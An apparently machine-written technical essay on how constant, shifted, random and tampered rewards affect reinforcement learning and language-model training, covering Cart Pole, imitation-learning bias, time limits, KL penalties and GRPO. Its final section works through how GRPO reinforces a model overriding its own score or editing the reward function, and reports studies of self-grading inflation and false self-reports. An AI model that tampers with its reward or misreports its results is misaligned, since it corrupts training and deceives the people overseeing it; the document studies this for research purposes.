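In a task that ends, the terminal state's potential must be 0, so the last reward must change by $-b/(1-\gamma)$ instead of $-b$. De Asis and colleagues explain this by treating the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves and that always gives a reward of 0. Shifting every reward by $-b$ includes shifting those endless zeros, and $-b/(1-\gamma)$ is the discounted sum of the shifts from the last step onward.

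The same correction stops the constant reward from favouring any policy in the parcel task. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 on ordinary steps, the last step should give 10. Delivering on the third step then earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 10, and so does every other policy, including one that never stops. All the preferences in the table arose because the reward after the end was implicitly 0.

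### Cart Pole and Mountain Car

The standard Cart Pole exercise deliberately uses a constant reward of 1 per step. This works because only failures end an episode early, so a longer episode means a better performance. The Farama Foundation lists a return of 475, out of a possible 500, as the task's reward threshold.

In Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, a car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag at the top of the right-hand hill. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must build up speed by rocking back and forth. The reward is −1 on every step, and the episode ends when the car reaches the flag or after 200 steps. A car that reaches the flag in 120 steps has a return of −120, while any car that fails has a return of −200.

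Neither reward function refers to the pole or the flag. If the two were swapped, the best policy for the cart would be to drop the pole as soon as possible, and the best policy for the car would be to stay in the valley. Removing the rule that ends an episode when the pole falls would do as much damage, even with the reward unchanged. If running off the track didn't end the episode either, every episode would last 500 steps and every policy would earn a total reward of 500.

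Cart Pole's optional reward, a single −1 at termination, also makes balancing best, but without discounting it doesn't distinguish policies that drop the pole early from those that drop it late. An episode in which the pole falls on step 10 gets the same −1 as one in which it falls on step 490, while the constant reward gives them totals of 10 and 490. Mountain Car's reward has a similar weakness, since a car that almost reaches the flag gets the same −200 as one that never moves.

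### Bias in imitation learning

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) describe a case in which the sign of the reward had much the same effect as a constant reward, although nobody had set one. They studied adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert from recordings. A neural network called the discriminator estimates the probability, $D$, that a given state and action came from the expert. The agent's reward rises as its behaviour becomes harder to tell from the expert's.

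A common choice of reward is $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative. Each further step therefore adds to the return, even if the agent imitates poorly, so this reward favours long episodes. Another common choice, $\log D$, is never positive, so each further step lowers the return and the agent benefits from ending the episode early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects survival bias and termination bias, and traces both to the implicit reward of 0 at the terminal state.

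Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An imitator can instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The discriminator correctly gives the step back a $D$ of 0, since the expert never takes it. That step earns no reward, but it lets the imitator earn the reward for the first move twice. An ideal discriminator comparing these two behaviours gives $D = 1/2$ for the move from 1 to 2 and $D = 2/3$ for the move to the goal, so the rewards are about 0.30 and 0.48 using base-10 logarithms. At a discount factor of 0.99, the detour earns about 1.06 and the expert's route about 0.77. The expert's route would win only if the reward for the first move were less than about 2% of the reward for the move to the goal.

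Kostrikov and colleagues also in effect tested a constant reward. They left the discriminator untrained and fixed its output at 0.5 for every state and action, so the reward was the same positive number on each step. The agent controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. Without any demonstrations, it scored around 1,000 on Hopper's own reward, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than an agent that had learned by directly copying the expert's actions. Hopper's own reward includes 1 for every step on which the robot stays up, and a standard episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. A robot that merely kept its balance would therefore also score about 1,000, so the agent's score doesn't mean that it learned a third of the expert's skill. The result shows how easily a good score on such a task can come from the rule that ends an episode when the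 robot falls. They conclude that it is hard to credit the learned reward for an agent's performance when any positive reward might have worked as well.

The opposite happened with a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks in as few steps as possible. With the never-negative reward and 600 human demonstrations, the agent failed completely. A third reward formula, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can take either sign, but it is also biased early in training, when the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's clumsy behaviour from the demonstrations. The rewards are then mostly negative, so the agent learns to end its episodes early.

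*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* remedies this by learning a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of leaving it at 0. The discriminator receives a marker for "episode over" and estimates whether the expert's episode would also have ended by then. With this change, the agent quickly learned the block tasks. According to the 2020 study of neutral reward functions, the method does not distinguish between kinds of ending, only some of which complete the task. In that study's implementation, the method also learned more slowly, since the agent has one more state to match.

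### Time limits

A time limit can also end an episode. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tasks in which the limit is part of the problem from tasks in which it is used only to restart the agent often and give it more varied experience. The same rewards can make different behaviour best in the two cases.

When the time limit is part of the problem, the agent needs to know how much time is left, because the best action can depend on it. Pardo and colleagues give the example of a task where the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1, but after jumping it is trapped and gets −1 on every remaining step. The best policy is to wait and jump at the last step. An agent that can't tell how much time is left does best by never jumping. When the time limit is only a convenience, the learning algorithm should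 treat the end as a truncation and still count the estimated later rewards.

In a small grid world, the best policy depends on whether the time limit is part of the task or only used for training. Reaching one corner gives a reward of 50 and reaching the opposite corner gives 20. Each move gives −1, standing still gives 0, and the episode stops after three steps. If the task itself ends after three steps, the best policy is to go to the nearest rewarded corner when it is within reach and otherwise to stand still. If the limit is only used for training, the best policy is to head for the corner with the reward of 50 from anywhere on the grid. The agents trained on these two versions each learned the best policy for their version.

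In the parcel task, how the program treats the time limit determines whether delivering on the last step ties with not delivering. Suppose the reward is a constant 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.9 and the limit is ten steps. If the limit is a real part of the task, delivering on the tenth step and not delivering at all both earn a return of 6.51. If the limit is only a convenience, a robot still holding its parcel after ten steps has further rewards to come, worth $0.9^{10} \times 10$, or 3.49, which bring its return to 10. A robot that delivered on the tenth step gets no further rewards, so its return stays at 6.51. The program can select either case with the termination and truncation flags, without changing any reward.

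With a limit of 300 steps and a clock, Hopper learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, when a fall would no longer lose it any reward. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". When the algorithm instead treated the limit as only a convenience for training, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. An agent with neither a clock nor any discounting learned to stay in one place and collect the bonus for staying upright.

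### What the other terms decide

When a constant reward makes all policies tie, even a small additional term in the objective can determine which is best. Suppose the parcel robot gets a reward of 1 at every step in episodes of fixed length, and the designers also subtract 0.01 for each movement to save its battery. This penalty was negligible compared with the reward for a delivery, but now only the penalty differs between policies, so the best policy is to stand still.

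For language models, the most important of these other terms is often the penalty for departing from a reference model. Its effect follows from a short derivation. For one prompt, let $r(y)$ be the reward for response $y$, $\pi(y)$ the probability that the model gives that response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ its probability under the reference model. With a penalty of strength $\beta > 0$, the objective is

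$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and dividing by a number $Z$ that makes the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Solving this definition for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

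$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the single best policy.

Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is strong and the best policy is right about 40% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, the default in TRL's RLOO program, the best policy is wrong only about once in a hundred million times.

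If the reward is a constant $c$, every reference probability gets the same factor $e^{c/\beta}$. $Z$ equals that factor as well, and the two cancel:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{c/\beta}}{e^{c/\beta}} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The best policy is the reference model itself, whatever the value of $c$ and however weak the penalty. A model that had already learned to answer correctly 90% of the time would now have 20% as its optimum. The incentive to return to 20% is slight, though. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty for staying at 90% is only about 0.06, compared with the reward of 1 that a correct answer used to earn. The constant can differ between prompts, because it cancels separately for each one. This is also why a reward model's scores don't need a fixed zero.

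The constant does not cancel if it is added for each token, because longer responses then collect more reward. If each token adds 0.001 and $\beta = 0.05$, a response with 100 extra tokens becomes $e^{0.1/0.05}$, or about 7.4, times as likely as a shorter one that was equally likely under the reference model. This is the same survival bias that a constant reward per step produces.

Scaling the rewards can now change the best policy too. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$. In the example with $\beta = 1$, doubling the rewards raises the best policy's success rate from 40% to 65%. Skalse and colleagues analyse a related objective that gives the agent a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. Under that objective, potential-based shaping still leaves the best policy unchanged, but positive scaling can change it.

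In a one-step choice, an entropy bonus of strength $\alpha$ is equivalent to a penalty for departing from a reference model that picks every option equally often. The best policy is proportional to $e^{r(y)/\alpha}$, and with a constant reward it chooses uniformly. With several steps this is no longer true in general, because the agent also gains from reaching states in which it will have more to choose from. The action value in Skalse and colleagues' version, written with $\alpha$, is

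$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\alpha \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(S',a')/\alpha}\Big]$$

Suppose an agent chooses between two doors, one leading to a room with a single exit and the other to a room with four. With no reward except the entropy bonus, no discounting and nothing beyond the exits, the first door has a value of 0 and the second a value of $\alpha \log 4$. The best policy therefore takes the second door 80% of the time, which makes all five complete routes equally likely. Ending early also cuts off the bonus for later choices, so in a task like the parcel robot's, the bonus can act like a small positive reward for every step.

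If every response earns the same reward and the objective has no other term, every policy is optimal. The policy that training produces then depends on the initial weights and the update rule. TRL's GRPO trainer leaves out one such term, the KL penalty, by default.

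## What a constant reward does to the training update

If every response earns the same reward, the gradient of the objective is zero, so an ideal training procedure would leave the policy unchanged. Real procedures estimate the gradient from a few samples, and some of these procedures change the policy anyway.

### The average update is zero

Let a language model answer a prompt $x$ with a response $y$, and let the reward be $c$ for every finished response. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of each sampled response's log-probability by its reward. Averaged over all the responses the model might give, this comes to

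$$\mathbb{E}\big[c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = c\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = c\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = c\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The first step uses the rule that the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's gradient divided by the quantity. The last step works because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1 for any setting of the weights.

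The result also holds for agents that take many steps, with $y$ standing for the whole sequence of actions, as long as the agent receives $c$ exactly once per rollout and there is no discounting. It fails when the agent receives $c$ at every step and rollouts differ in length, because the reward then favours longer rollouts if $c$ is positive and shorter ones if $c$ is negative.

### Single updates can be large

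Consider a policy with two actions, A and B, and a single parameter $\theta$. The probability of A is $\sigma(\theta)$, which is 50% at $\theta = 0$. The learning rate is 0.1, there is no baseline, and the agent happens to sample A. The derivative of $\log \sigma(\theta)$ is $1 - \sigma(\theta)$, or 0.5 at the start. With a reward of 1, $\theta$ rises by $0.1 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, and the probability of A becomes about 51%. With a reward of 100, $\theta$ rises by 5, and the probability of A becomes about 99%. (If each action had its own parameter, the figures would be 52.5% and 99.995%.)

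If the agent had sampled B, $\theta$ would have fallen by the same amount, so the average change is zero, as the derivation requires. But a training run gets only one of the two outcomes. Although the size of the constant doesn't affect which policy is best, here it determines whether one random choice changes the policy slightly or makes it choose the same action almost every time.

In the second case, the agent now samples B less than once in a hundred tries, and each further A makes B slightly rarer. There are even odds that the agent will not try B again in its next 15,000 updates or so. When it does try B, $\theta$ falls by about 10 in one step. This makes B the more likely action only if it happens within the first 2,200 updates or so, because after that the small steps have raised $\theta$ above 10. The average stays at zero because the rare, large steps back balance the long stretches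 of tiny steps towards A.

A negative constant has the opposite effect. A reward of −1 lowers the probability of the sampled action to about 49%, so the policy moves away from whichever action it just took.

### Baselines

Subtracting a baseline of $c$ from the reward removes the effect, since every sampled action then has an advantage of exactly 0. A baseline does not bias training in other cases either. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves this with the equation above, replacing $c$ with the baseline. If the baseline $b$ is wrong, every action gets the advantage $c - b$, which acts like a positive constant reward when $b$ is too low and a negative one when $b$ is too high.

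In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied what such errors do when the rewards do carry information. They call a policy's behaviour "committal" when a low baseline makes it repeat actions it has already tried. In one experiment, the right action gave a reward of 1, the wrong one gave 0, and the baseline was −1, so even the wrong action had a positive weight. The policy settled on the wrong action in 5%, 14% or 22% of 100 runs, with larger step sizes failing more often. These runs used natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps after rare actions.

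For this variant, Chung and colleagues prove that with any fixed negative baseline, the agent has a positive probability of choosing the wrong action forever. The proof considers a run in which the agent only ever picks the wrong action, so the right action's reward doesn't affect the result. The agent can therefore also get stuck on one action when both actions give a positive constant reward and there is no baseline. With plain policy gradient, as in the example with A and B, the agent will eventually try the other action, though it may take a very long time.

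Textbooks usually justify baselines as a way to reduce the variance of the updates. Chung and colleagues tested this with three actions that had rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They found the baseline with the lowest variance, then shifted it up or down by 0.5. Both shifts raise the variance by the same amount. With the higher baseline, all 15 plotted runs reached the best action. With both the lower baseline and the minimum-variance one, some runs settled on the second-best action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) similarly concludes that a baseline equal to the state's value helps natural policy gradient mainly by making its updates less aggressive.

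Many algorithms use a neural network, the critic, to estimate the baseline. If the reward is always 1 and the critic still predicts 0.3, every response gets an advantage of +0.7. Until the critic learns to predict 1, training makes whatever responses the model produces more likely.

### Equal rewards in GRPO

GRPO has no critic to wait for. In a group of $K$ responses, the advantage of response $i$ is

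$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K) + \epsilon}$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. In a group of eight with two correct answers, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the grader is stuck and gives all eight responses the same reward $c$, whether 0 or 1, the numerator is $c - c = 0$ for every response, and the group contributes nothing to the update.

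*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this advantage collapse. It is also common with working graders, because a model may get every attempt at a hard problem wrong or every attempt at an easy one right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $K$ attempts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. *I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts this at about 18.5% for $p = 0.1$ and $K = 16$. The table adds other cases.

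| Chance of success per attempt | All 8 attempts fail | All 16 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% |
| 10% | 43% | 18.5% |
| 20% | 17% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 5.8% | 0.3% |

The average success rate over a dataset can hide the problem. If the model solves half of the prompts 20% of the time and never solves the rest, its average is 10%, but about 51% of groups of 16 attempts will fail entirely. Groups that succeed entirely have no effect either. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that a group has any effect as $1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$, where $p$ is the success rate on the prompt and $K$ is the group size.

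#### How often it happens and what it costs

He and colleagues trained six of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models on 500 mathematics problems of medium difficulty. With groups of eight, the share of groups in which every answer received the same reward ranged from 28% for the largest model (14 billion parameters) to 45% for the smallest (0.5 billion). For a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, the answers were all wrong in 24.8% of groups and all correct in 15.2%.

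They also compared 245 combinations of model size, problem difficulty and group size. The share of collapsed groups in the first 100 steps accounted for 62% of the variance in final accuracy. Part of this correlation must come from model size and problem difficulty, because a small model on hard problems would have more collapsed groups and lower final accuracy even if the collapse did no harm.

Equal rewards mostly waste computation, because the model has to write every response before the program can compare the rewards. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 35% of queries had no effect in training runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. At 35%, a developer needs about 1.5 times as many queries to fill a batch with useful ones. The paper's method, AERO, first tries eight responses per query, makes extra attempts only on queries with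 no success, and discards surplus wrong answers. It cut total computation by 48% and 47% for the two model sizes, with slightly better final accuracy.

Collapsed groups can sometimes be useful, however. Plyusov and colleagues found that groups of eight gave better accuracy on a single attempt than groups of two, but a lower chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts. They attribute this to small groups often leaving the policy unchanged, which preserves rare correct solutions that a medium-sized group would fail to sample and then make less likely.

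#### Remedies

He and colleagues compared four ways of treating uniform groups, using a mathematical Qwen model with 7 billion parameters:

| Treatment | Share of responses used | Cost of generating responses | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them (ordinary GRPO) | 100% | 1.0× | 65.0% |
| Drop them | 62.4% | 1.0× | 67.1% |
| Replace them with new groups (DAPO) | 54.4% | 1.8× | 68.3% |
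| Add invented rewards | 100% | 1.0× | 74.1% |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems. Dropping uniform groups can affect training even though their advantages are zero, because the remaining groups then count for more in the average. The last method, which He and colleagues propose, includes made-up scores when computing the group's mean and standard deviation, so the real responses no longer sit exactly at the mean. It did best here, but the same model's score on the easier GSM8K problems fell from 86.3% before training to 69.7% after it, so the results are better evidence of how the methods rank than of the benefit of training.

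When every answer in a group fails, *I-SDPO* shows a copy of the model the correct solution and trains the original to match the copy's word probabilities. Average accuracy on science questions in four fields was 70.3%, up from 56.7% with GRPO.

These remedies assume that the grader works. If a broken grader gives every response a 1, the formula for invented rewards gives each response in a group of eight an advantage of about +0.81, which brings back the committal behaviour that GRPO's baseline had prevented. If the grader gives every response a 0, each advantage is about −0.81. AERO has a similar weakness with uniform groups because it replaces a success rate of 8 out of 8 with an estimate of 9 out of 10, so every response again scores above the baseline. With a grader stuck at 0, *I-SDPO* would turn into pure imitation on every prompt that has a reference solution. A program that replaces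 uniform groups would find no usable replacements, which would at least make the fault obvious.

### What else can move the weights

When all advantages are zero, the reward contributes nothing to the update, but other terms may still change the policy. In the GRPO gradient that Zhang, Han and colleagues write out, the penalty for departing from the reference model is a separate term that does not contain the advantage. It pulls the policy back towards the reference model, which is also the optimum under a constant reward. If training starts from the reference model, this pull is zero at first, so under a constant reward the policy may not change at all.

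An entropy bonus also applies whatever the rewards are, and it changes the policy from the first step unless the policy already maximizes the bonus.

Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. With a learning rate of one in a million and a decay setting of 0.01, which are typical of careful fine-tuning, 1,000 steps shrink the weights by about 0.001%. With the same decay setting, training a small network for a million steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 would shrink its weights by about 95%. Smaller weights in the final layer bring the scores of different actions closer together, so the policy drifts towards choosing at random.

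Momentum matters only if the reward becomes constant partway through training. Adam, the most widely used optimiser, moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients, and by default it keeps 90% of that average at each step. If the gradient drops to zero, the weights keep moving in the old direction, and the remaining steps add up to roughly nine times the last step before the drop. Adam also divides the average by the typical size of recent gradients. Once the reward no longer contributes to the gradient and Adam's estimate of that size has shrunk to match, even a weak penalty can produce steps of nearly normal size.

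### Value-based learning

Some agents have no separate policy network and choose the action with the highest estimated value. In Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, the agent moves its estimate for an action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. In an endless task with a constant reward, all estimates tend to the number $Q$ that satisfies

$$Q = c + \gamma Q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

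With $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, every action is worth 10 in every state, so leftover error in the agent's value estimates determines which one it picks. If a network estimates the values of two actions as 9.98 and 10.01, an agent that always takes the higher one will choose the second action every time, and its behaviour may look purposeful.

Early in training, the errors affect which actions the agent chooses. If all estimates start at 0 and the reward is always 1, the estimate for the first action tried rises above the others, so an agent that never explores will repeat that action. If the reward is always −1, the estimate for each action tried falls below those for the untried actions, so the same agent tries them all.

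### Random rewards

A random reward, like a constant one, contains no information about the response, but it still changes the weights. Suppose a program gives each response 1 or 0 by tossing a coin. The advantages average zero and do not depend on what the model wrote, so the average update is zero, leaving aside a correction called clipping. But individual updates are rarely zero, because the chance that all the rewards in a group of 16 responses match is about 1 in 33,000. Nearly every group therefore pushes the weights in an arbitrary direction.

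Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this way and measured its accuracy on MATH-500. The model started at 49.4%. After 300 steps of GRPO, it had gained:

| Rule for giving a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 29.1 |
| The answer matches the model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| The answer matches a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
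| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| The response contains a non-empty answer box | 13.8 |

By contrast, Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 mostly performed the same or worse after training with the uninformative rewards.

Shao and colleagues varied the chance of a reward between 0 and 70%, with 0 as the control. At 0, every response got the same reward and the model did not change. At 0.1%, 30%, 50% and 70%, it gained 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. One reward in a thousand is enough because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If one response in a group of 16 gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, its advantage is about +3.9, while the others get −0.26 each.

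Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's authors, writes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that an overly strict checker gives gradients close to zero, but a buggy one that assigns credit wrongly still changes the policy, in whatever direction the implementation biases it.

### Why the scores rose

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's use of Python code, which began before training. At that point, 65% of its responses contained code, which it could not run. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28%. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the original model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, while the same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6 points. This is good evidence that writing code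 accounts for part of the gain, but it doesn't explain why random rewards made the model do it more often.

Shao and colleagues propose that clipping is the cause. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of responses, and clipping stops these updates from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved too far from its value when the batch was sampled, typically by 20%. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2% before it is clipped. A token at 90% can never reach its upper limit, which would be 108%, but it can reach its lower limit of 72%. Clipping can therefore limit random downward pushes on a likely token but not upward ones, so choices that were already likely become more so. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, the rise in code and the reliable gain in accuracy disappeared, although some unclipped runs improved by chance.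 In June 2025 they left the exact mechanism to future work, but in their February 2026 revision clipping is central to the explanation.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and got nearly the opposite result. Their unclipped runs often improved, and some clipped runs declined. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is weaker evidence than the improved unclipped runs, because the ordinary part points in random directions and largely cancels out over many updates, whereas a small bias can accumulate. In these experiments, the model's choices became less varied with clipping and more varied without it, but accuracy could rise in either case.

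Chen and colleagues argue instead that strong models benefit from random rewards. The accuracy of a Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of training on random rewards without clipping, then fell after its gradients exploded. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. They calculate how much of the correct reward's signal a random reward destroys, and find that less is lost when most answers are already right. But when a coin toss sets the reward, correct answers get an average advantage of zero however strong the model is, so this analysis may explain why strong models suffer less disruption, but not why they improve.

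Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems published after the Qwen model was released, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. Correct rewards gave steady improvement, random rewards gave unstable training with no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged its ability.

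This makes it doubtful that random rewards taught the model any mathematics. It does not prove that memorisation caused the whole gain on MATH-500, since long arithmetic differs from competition problems in other ways, including how much writing code might help. The results from Chen and colleagues are also inconclusive. The smaller Qwen model's failure suggests that contamination alone is not enough, but they note that their improved Llama model came from a base model and a teacher that both showed signs of contamination.

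Some of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format, which wraps a question in conversation markers, greatly reduced the untrained Qwen models' accuracy. Much of the apparent improvement restored accuracy the models already had without the format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the original team, reports that prompting the untrained model with meaningless placeholder text raised its accuracy by 19.4%, nearly as much as the coin toss did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu list the original paper among several whose reported scores differ from official or standardised evaluations. For example, it gives the untrained model 49.4% on MATH-500, while He and colleagues give it 60.8%.

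*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues found that rewards other than correctness changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with a random reward as a control. If a new reward function does no better than a random reward on the same model and test, the rise in accuracy is not evidence that the new reward taught the model anything.

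## Which behaviour is reinforced when the reward is overridden during training

An agent that overrides its reward during training may change the score of only the current rollout or of every rollout, and the change may take effect immediately or only in later episodes. These differences determine whether training makes the override more likely. Few experiments have tested these cases separately, so most of the numerical examples here are inferred from the update rules rather than measured.

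### One changed score

Suppose a coding model makes eight attempts at the same problem, and GRPO compares their scores. Three attempts solve the problem honestly and score 1, and four fail and score 0. In the remaining attempt, the model changes its own score to 100. The mean is 12.875 and the population standard deviation is about 32.9, so the advantages are

$$\frac{100-12.875}{32.9} \approx +2.65, \qquad \frac{1-12.875}{32.9} \approx -0.36, \qquad \frac{0-12.875}{32.9} \approx -0.39$$

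The update strongly reinforces the override and discourages honest success almost as much as it does failure. If the eighth attempt had failed, each honest success would have had an advantage of +1.29.

A smaller false score does less harm. If the model writes 2, honest success still has an advantage of +0.54. At 5, the mean is exactly 1, so honest success has an advantage of 0, and above 5 training discourages it. Further increases soon stop mattering. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *STAR-GRPO* that when one rollout has a positive score and the other $G-1$ have 0, each of the others gets an advantage of $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$, however large the one score is. For eight rollouts this is −0.378, whether the model writes 100 or a million. The version of GRPO that Mishra and colleagues derive does not divide by the standard deviation, so a larger false score would produce a larger update. With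 a false score of 100, the advantages would be +87.1 for the rollout that wrote it, −11.9 for honest success and −12.9 for failure.

If the training program caps scores at 1, the group has four 1s and four 0s. The override and the honest successes all get an advantage of +1, and the failures get −1. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) calls this a "reward symmetry" between hacking and legitimate solving, and proposes to break it by lowering the advantage of rollouts whose internal activations resemble those of known shortcuts.

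With capped scores, the override gets the same advantage as a successful honest attempt, but more than the average honest attempt. Honest attempts in this group succeeded three times out of seven, so their average advantage is (3 − 4)/7, or about −0.14, while the override got +1. Training therefore still favours overriding the reward over attempting the problem honestly. If all seven honest attempts fail, the cap makes no difference, because a single 1 among zeros gets the same +2.65 as a single 100. If all seven succeed, the capped override's advantage is zero. Training with capped scores should therefore reinforce the override most on problems that the model can't solve.

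GRPO also reinforces everything else in the rollout that contains the override. Mishra and colleagues prove that when the only reward comes at the end, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. The update therefore makes the edit more likely, along with the search that led to it and any wrong code the model wrote along the way. Using a critic that estimates the expected return after each step can assign credit more selectively. If its estimate is 0.3 before the edit and 1 after it, the edit gets an advantage of +0.7, and the later steps get about 0.

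If developers detect the override, the effect of correcting its score depends on whether they do so before or after computing the advantages. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training coding agents, describes setting the reward to 0 for attempts that relied on a leaked answer, then recomputing the group's statistics. In the example, this would restore the advantage of +1.29 for honest success and give the override −0.77, the same as a failure. If the developers only cancelled the override's own advantage, the three honest successes would keep their −0.36. Tian and colleagues make this objection to methods that reduce a suspicious rollout's weight only after computing the advantages.

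*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested a simple override that affects one score at a time. "Wireheading" is an older word for reward tampering, from experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated their own brains through electrodes. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, each answered a question and then graded their own answer from 0 to 1. In one condition, this grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality.

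The effect was largest for one-sentence summaries of news articles, where the outside score measured word overlap with a reference summary. When Llama-3.1-8B set its own reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the outside score was about 0.05. A model trained on the outside score, without self-grading, reached about 0.20 on that score. Self-grades exceeded the outside score by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, and control over the reward added roughly 0.37. Mistral-7B also inflated its grades but still got 75% of simple arithmetic problems right, so a model that inflates its own reward can still do the task.

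Once a model gives itself nearly 1 every time, its reward is almost constant and the baseline rises to match. This suggests that training then no longer improves the summaries or changes the model's habit of awarding top grades.

Training can reinforce an override only after it occurs in a rollout. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a similar game in which models reported whether their own answers were correct and auditors seldom checked. The models made false claims by chance, received a reward and then made them more often. Even rare behaviour can start this process. If a model overrides its score in 1% of attempts, about 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain an override. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also lists reinforcement of successful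 cheating during training among its main findings.

### A change that other rollouts share

Now suppose the model edits the reward function itself, and the program gives all eight rollouts a score of 100. Because the scores are equal, every advantage is zero, so the reward reinforces neither the edit nor honest work.

An edit can also affect only some rollouts in the group, for example those that run on the same machine. If it gives a reward of 100 to $m$ of the eight rollouts, and the unedited scores are negligible, the affected rollouts have an advantage of about $\sqrt{(8-m)/m}$ and the others about $-\sqrt{m/(8-m)}$.

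| Rollouts that get 100 | Their advantage | Advantage of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | (none left) |

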